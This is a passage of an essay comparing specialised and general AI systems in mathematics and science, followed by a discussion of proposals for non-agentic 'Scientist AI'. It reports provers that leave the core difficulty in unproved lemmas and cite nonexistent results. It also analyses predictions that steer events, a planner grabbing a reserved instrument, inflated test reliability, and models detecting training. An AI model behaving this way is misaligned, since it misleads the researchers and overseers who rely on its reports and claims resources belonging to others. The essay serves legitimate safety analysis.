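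The researchers then removed parts of the system. The basic loop, without AlphaProof or shared drafts, also solved all nine problems. Neither AlphaProof searching alone nor the basic loop with smaller Gemini models solved any. The difference between the basic loop and AlphaProof alone is large, even though the full system had already solved these nine problems, which favours Gemini somewhat, and AlphaProof ran without its training on variants.

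The Meta paper *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison. It gave general models an efficient set of Lean tools and a loop that keeps them working until a proof passes or the budget runs out. The table combines the two studies, with published scores for the specialised provers. Leanstral 1.5 is a model that the French company Mistral trained for work in Lean.

| Problems | Specialised prover | General model in a simple loop |
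|---|---|---|
| 9 Erdős problems | AlphaProof: 0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 9 |
| 100 research problems with known solutions | AlphaProof: 50 | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 64; GPT-5.6 Sol: 78 |
| 100 advanced algebra problems | Leanstral 1.5: 34 | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 43; GPT-5.6 Sol: 90 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, matched AlphaProof's 50 research problems at an estimated cost of less than 30 cents each. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO for about eight dollars each.

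These comparisons don't isolate the effect of specialisation. AlphaProof's network is small and its Olympiad version dates from 2024, while the general models are newer and mostly far larger. The general models' training data may also have included some of the solutions, though that can't explain success on open problems, and Moalla and colleagues' loop settled eight of the 236 open problems it tried. A fairer test would train one copy of a recent large model only on Lean and another on Lean plus everything else, with the same budget for both.

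The general models were also trained extensively in mathematics, so their advantage over AlphaProof shows only that narrow practice works better when a model already has broad knowledge, not that narrow practice is useless.

Some specialised provers still do well on competition problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, a prover trained to use Lean tools, solved 11 of 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Aristotle, which combines a fine-tuned proof-search model with informal reasoning, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. But long research papers are harder. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), Aristotle failed on two papers after tens of hours, while a harness built for long projects formalised all seven target theorems.

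### Persistence in the loop

The simple loops also offer evidence about where persistence comes from. Moalla and colleagues' system automatically starts another round when a proof is rejected, and the model is instructed not to give up just because a problem is open. One successful attempt lasted 95 hours and another took 1,123 rounds. On six open Erdős problems, a single attempt with detailed instructions did better than six with one-line instructions, with the same spending limit per attempt.

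The loop solved 83 of the algebra problems. Claude Code, which lets the model decide when to stop, solved 73 with the same model, instructions and Lean tools. Part of what looks like a model's determination therefore comes from software that keeps it from stopping, much as Sumner's encouragement kept the zeta project going.

Tsoukalas and colleagues found that when their system failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words, and left that lemma unproved. Instructing it not to do this didn't stop it. It also cited nonexistent results from the literature as support. Lean accepts neither as a finished proof, so these behaviours wasted computing time without producing false theorems. In a field without such a checker, they could mislead people.

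### What specialised systems leave to others

A specialised system starts after people have chosen the question and put it into the right form. AlphaFold doesn't determine which protein matters for a disease, and GraphCast can't request another weather balloon over the Atlantic. AlphaProof's 80 million training problems came from problems that people had written, and ether0's developers chose its tasks and wrote its checkers.

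Turning a question into formal language is itself hard. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of more than 7,500 mathematical statements in Lean, has corrected 291 that didn't match their intended meaning. AlphaProof helps find such errors by regularly trying to prove and disprove the statements. A suspiciously easy success usually means that the statement was formalised incorrectly. A person or a general model still has to work out what the mathematician meant.

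Developing new concepts is a further step. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed library of ideas, while research often adds to it. They describe taste, the sense of which ideas are interesting, as an open problem. AlphaProof also can't read papers that might suggest new ideas, because its only input is the current proof state.

General models can read the literature, propose definitions and design experiments, though people still supplied much of the direction in the Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis work. *Turing Agent* (2026) divides formal verification among coordinated agents, some of which write the definitions and statements while others write the proofs. These agents do some of the work AlphaProof left to people, but using them reintroduces the broader abilities that a specialised system does without.

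### Which fields general systems are taking over

General systems are largely overtaking specialised ones in formal proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specially trained systems towards simple loops around general models. AlphaProof still helps in some cases. On Erdős problem 125, the full version of Nexus, which includes AlphaProof, was much cheaper than the basic loop, and all 16 of Moalla and colleagues' attempts failed. But even there, Gemini, a general model, used AlphaProof as a tool.

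Results in chemistry are mixed and change quickly. *Chem-R* (2025) reported that a specialised model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, ether0 and several single-task systems. In the 2026 polymer study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on several basic tasks but struggled to design polymers, and smaller models trained on polymers came closer to the target designs. General models have improved since both studies. ether0's failure on a reworded task suggests that small chemistry models can perform best on the questions they were trained on and still be unreliable on others.

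Weather is different because text isn't a sensible format for global forecasts, however well a language model reasons. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares GraphCast and two other specialised models with a physics model, and includes no language model. GraphCast's global grid has about a million points, each with values at 13 heights, so a language model would have to write more than 13 million numbers to describe a single variable, such as temperature, for one six-hour step.

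Protein structure prediction resembles weather forecasting in this respect. The output is a set of coordinates, and a model learns how they depend on the sequence from large amounts of data, with little that it could usefully reason through in words. A general agent that needs a structure will usually do better to run AlphaFold than to predict the structure itself.

Specialised systems therefore seem most secure where the task is a fixed mapping from measurements to numbers and there are many past examples. Their advantage is shrinking where the work consists of text, a reliable checker gives feedback and each failure calls for a new idea. Outcome-based training of language models also works best under these conditions.

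## Proposals for a scientific AI that is not an agent

Several researchers have proposed more general systems that would help with the work AlphaFold and AlphaProof leave to people, such as choosing experiments, without pursuing goals of their own.

### Tools and services

The simplest proposal is a tool that only answers questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in 2011 and used Google Maps as his example. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it or ask for another. In a passage quoted in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky describes two steps. The program first works out which action would score best on some measure. A tool then shows the user the result, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so Karnofsky expected that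 they could run even a very capable system as a tool.

The wording of an answer can still influence people. A participant in the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* therefore expects a tool to work out its answer separately from deciding how to word it. Otherwise the system might choose wording that makes the answer come true.

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes many AI services instead of one general agent. Each service does a bounded task, such as searching the literature or designing a protein, with limited time and resources. Other services work on improving them. Some services may plan or act, but only within their task. The Fermat project had a somewhat similar structure, with thousands of separate proofs, although general-purpose agents did the work. Drexler doesn't claim that services make agents harmless. *Unfortunately,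 I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later clarification that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

### How Scientist AI would work

The most detailed proposal is Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes as a system for understanding the world rather than acting in it. It combines a world model, which proposes causal theories that could explain the observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

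The world model weighs each theory T by how well it explains the data and how short it is:

P(T | data) ∝ P(data | T) · 2^(−L)

where L is the length of the theory in bits. If one theory is 10 bits longer than another, it must make the data 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable to draw level.

The inference machine averages the theories' predictions, weighting each by the theory's probability. Suppose one theory of how a drug works has a probability of 70% and predicts a 1% chance of liver damage, while its rival has a probability of 30% and predicts a 50% chance. The estimated risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 15.7%. A system that used only the likelier theory would give an estimate of 1%.

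No computer could go through every possible theory, so neural networks would have to approximate both the world model and the inference machine. Much of the inference machine's training data could come from simulations by the world model. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go. The rules fit on a page, and although the best moves are very hard to work out, a network can learn to play well from games generated with those rules. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, though they acknowledge that researchers had so far tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields.

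The system also has to learn from human writing without taking on the writers' goals. It would record a sentence as "someone wrote X" and treat the truth of X as one possible cause of the writing. A claim that a drug is safe might have been written because trials went well, or because the manufacturer paid the writer. An ordinary language model instead learns to continue the text as its writer would.

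### What it removes, and how agency might return

Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and could act only by returning probabilities. A program trained to accurately estimate the probability that a scan shows a tumour has no preference between outcomes, but one trained to give tumours double weight does. Scientist AI could still predict what a plan would achieve, so it would have much of the knowledge needed for planning.

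They also describe several ways in which agency might return. For example, a prediction can change the event it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is low, but a 95% chance if the forecast is high, because customers would rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate, so the system's choice between them would largely decide what happens to the bank. To avoid this, users could ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast. A second copy of the system could then judge whether publishing the answer would cause harm.

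A system rewarded for accuracy over time might learn to make the world more predictable. Scientist AI would therefore train on a fixed dataset, and the effects of its answers would not feed back into that training. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't follow a plan from one to the next. It would reject questions with contradictory premises, which are another risk because they have no single correct probability and leave the system free to choose one.

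A theory in the world model could also contain hidden instructions to pursue some aim. Such instructions would make the theory longer and so less probable to begin with, and Bengio and colleagues expect elaborate agency to need many extra bits. But this argument applies to ideal theories, and a neural network that only approximates them could still contain something unwanted in its weights.

Finally, a user could ask the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. That would make the system part of an agent, even if every answer was honest.

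### What LawZero has done since

Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding. Its most substantial result on Scientist AI is a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026). The proposed system combines a Predictor, which gives probabilities, with an Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements to help the Predictor reason. Separate code that people can audit takes any actions, and a guardrail withholds answers that seem too dangerous.

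The main requirement is consequence invariance, which means training must never favour a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. The paper illustrates a strict version with a marker that moves left or right along a line, with each forecast shifting the odds of the next move. A Predictor that met the condition couldn't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 would require an equal pull towards −5 on the other side. The condition doesn't rule out all steering, because the Predictor could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image.

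The main theorem sorts possible Predictors by how well they do on the training objective. It then gives the bound

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of performance before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The bound follows almost directly from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether R and C are really small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be modest because nothing in training points towards such errors. Both expectations are assumptions, which LawZero proposes to test by experiment.

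Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't meet this requirement when the reward depends on the effects of the model's actions, as it did in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment with a flawed test.

The safety argument doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the Predictor. The paper describes what the software for converting ordinary text into "someone wrote X" must do, but doesn't provide a finished version.

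LawZero researchers have also run experiments on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence and asked it to identify the sentence. The models could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one that developers have used during training and one that they sometimes apply when a model is in use. The researchers discuss whether this ability could let a model detect that it is being trained, regardless of the text it is reading. If so, leaving the system out of its own questions, one of the safeguards in the 2025 plan, might not be enough to prevent situational awareness.

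Scientist AI's probabilities also need to be consistent with one another. In the drug example, asking it directly about liver damage should give the same 15.7% as asking about each theory and combining the answers. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that current frontier models are not trained for this. It cites findings that language models break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one.

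No working Scientist AI exists yet to compare with agents. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. So it may be some time before anyone can judge Scientist AI as a research tool.

### Why tools might lose to agents

Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents because relying on people makes tools slower and can introduce errors. If a person accounts for half of the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double its speed. In chess played by teams of people and computers, people once helped a great deal by choosing among the computer's suggestions. As the programs improved, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, decided more of the games.

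Gwern's second reason is that choosing actions makes a system better at learning and reasoning. An agent can decide which data to study, how long to think about a question and what to measure next. It can also choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn to recognize when acting doesn't help.

A small calculation shows how much such choices can matter. Suppose a scientist must decide between two equally likely hypotheses using a test that is right 90% of the time. If the scientist fixes the number of tests in advance and goes with the majority, three tests give an error rate of 2.8% and five give 0.9%. If the scientist instead stops as soon as one hypothesis is two results ahead, the error rate is 1.2% with an average of 2.4 tests, about half as many as the five-test plan uses for similar accuracy.

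But this stopping rule is simple enough for a person to follow. Many of the other choices on Gwern's list, such as which parts of an input to concentrate on, happen inside the computer and don't require any aim in the outside world. Scientist AI would make some of these choices too. It could reason for longer about hard questions and practise on simulated cases where its estimates are poor. Gwern is right that choosing helps, but a system can make many useful choices without learning from the effects of its actions on the world.

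Even if the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, its advantage may be small. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from predicting fixed text, and several of the mathematics experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. If the same holds for research, a good predictor might already have most of the knowledge and abilities a research agent needs.

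In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer the worry about competition differently. They argue that the code around the Predictor can search databases, run simulations and use other tools, so the Predictor itself needs no goals. In saying this, they accept much of Gwern's point, since the system as a whole still has to act.

### Choosing an experiment

Experiments are the hardest case for a system that doesn't act, because scientists often have to change something in the world to learn about it. In the 2025 plan, Scientist AI would propose experiments based on how much scientists should expect to learn from them, and people would carry them out.

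The usual measure is expected information gain, which is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the result. For two hypotheses with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Two equally likely hypotheses have an uncertainty of 1 bit. After a test that is right 90% of the time, one of them has a probability of 90%, whichever result comes up, and the remaining uncertainty is H(0.9) = 0.47 bits. The expected information gain is about 0.53 bits. A test that is right 60% of the time would gain only 0.03 bits, so it would rank far lower. Repeating the 90% test would add only another 0.21 bits on average, so a different experiment might be the better choice.

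When there are many theories, Scientist AI would estimate these gains by simulation. It would pick a candidate experiment, draw a theory at random, weighted by probability, and simulate the result as if that theory were true. After many simulations, one neural network could estimate the gain from new experiments, and a second could learn to propose informative ones more often. The second network would learn from a reward that comes from simulations rather than laboratory experiments.

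Ranking experiments this way is not goal pursuit in the sense that matters most here. Swapping the two hypotheses leaves the 0.53 bits unchanged, so the calculation doesn't favour either of them being true. It does favour experiments that teach scientists more. But if the scientists ignore the list, the system doesn't look for another way to get those experiments done, so it doesn't want the results in Soares's sense either.

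The ranking can still be a bad guide to which experiments to run, because information gain does not measure cost or harm. For example, a trial that withholds a working treatment from patients could rank above a safe test on cells. Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI as a guardrail to reject dangerous or unethical proposals.

The ranking also compares only theories that somebody or something has already proposed. If both hypotheses are wrong, the calculation still gives 0.53 bits, and the result will make one of the wrong hypotheses look more likely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their system could miss good theories altogether, and compare it to someone who can't see trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Soares's point about surprises is strongest here, because a surprising result may call for a theory that wasn't on the list.

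### When the system also runs the experiment

Letting a system run the top experiment on its list changes little if somebody has approved the experiment and the system stops after running it. Letting the system plan several steps ahead is a larger change.

Suppose a system has time for two steps and an instrument that is right 60% of the time. It can test twice, or it can first get access to an instrument that is right 90% of the time and then test once. Getting access provides no information by itself, so a system that looks only one step ahead will test with the first instrument. A system that looks two steps ahead will get access first, because one test with the better instrument provides 0.53 bits, while two tests with the first provide 0.06 bits in total.

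That is good science if the better instrument is available. But the planner would make the same calculation if another team had reserved the instrument, because information gain doesn't account for other people's claims to equipment. A planner with the harmless aim of learning can therefore have a reason to take resources it shouldn't, as the instrumental convergence argument predicts. The incentive is limited, though, because no amount of equipment can provide more than 1 bit of information about which of two equally likely hypotheses is true.

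Learning from real results adds another risk, because a system rewarded for the information it appears to gain can benefit from making a test look more reliable than it is. Recording the 90% test as 99% reliable would raise its apparent gain from 0.53 to 0.92 bits. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues warn that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information, and suggest ruling out such actions from the start. According to the 2026 paper, training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would also bring back the pressure the design is meant to avoid. New results could still be added to the dataset as ordinary observations for a later training run.

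### Whether such a system is possible

AlphaFold and GraphCast already make predictions without having goals, though each works in a single field. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its world, but their theorem does not show that every system with a world model must be an agent. Theory therefore does not seem to rule out a general predictor without goals.

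*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, casts more doubt on such proposals. It argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is again OpenAI's o1, but o1 was trained by reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about a system trained only to explain fixed data.

The best evidence would come from a large Predictor placed in a simulated world where its forecasts affect events, as in the bank example. If it gave coherent probabilities and didn't steer events towards any particular outcome, that would strongly support LawZero's approach. If it steered events despite having no reward for doing so, Soares and Yudkowsky's view would look much stronger.

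### Whether it would match agents at research

So far, the evidence from mathematics favours systems that can act and respond to feedback, such as the simple loops that outperformed AlphaProof. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that takes a research project from idea to finished paper without human help. One of the agent's papers passed peer review at a machine learning workshop in 2025. The agent is unrelated to LawZero's similarly named design. Neither result compares an agent with a general predictor whose suggestions people carry out.

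The advantage of agents probably depends on how long each experiment takes. Suppose a person needs a minute to approve each attempt at a proof, which a computer can check in a second. Approval then makes each attempt take 61 times as long. If the person needs a day to approve an experiment that takes three weeks, approval adds only about 5% to the time. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative. In Zitnik's approach, AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses as results come in, and scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Waiting for their decisions would add relatively little time in this field.

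Automation could change that. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes AI systems that design experiments, run them in automated laboratories, process the results and start again. If an automated experiment takes an hour, waiting a day for approval makes each round 25 times as long.

Simulated laboratories like those in *Openhagen Worlds* would allow a fair comparison between a non-agentic system and an agent. The non-agentic system would only rank the possible measurements, and a simple program would carry out the top-ranked one. The agent would be trained from the same starting model and have the same measurement budget. If both reached the right conclusion equally often, agency would add little to the choice of experiments. In some of the laboratories, the true explanation should be one that neither system starts with, because a ranking of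 known hypotheses is weakest there.

### Whether people would leave it as a tool

Even if a predictor could perform as well as agents, people might still turn it into an agent. Moalla and colleagues' loop shows that this can take very little software. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the tool itself might recommend the change. A user might ask for the best plan using all available resources. The AI is one of the most useful of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

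*Aren't AIs just tools?* points out that companies also face commercial pressure to build agents, because their customers want them. LawZero is working on agentic extensions of Scientist AI, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's summary of the safety argument. *LLMs as a planning overhang* expects people to build agents whatever happens, and warns that good planning tools would make those agents more capable as soon as they arrive. It also considers whether slowing down work on such tools would be safer.

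An agent built around an honest predictor could still be safer than one trained by reward. Its goals would be written in readable code, and the predictor could estimate the harm from each action before the agent takes it. But anyone who controls the code can change the goals or remove the harm check. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures can't solve this problem alone, and call for laws, regulation and international treaties.
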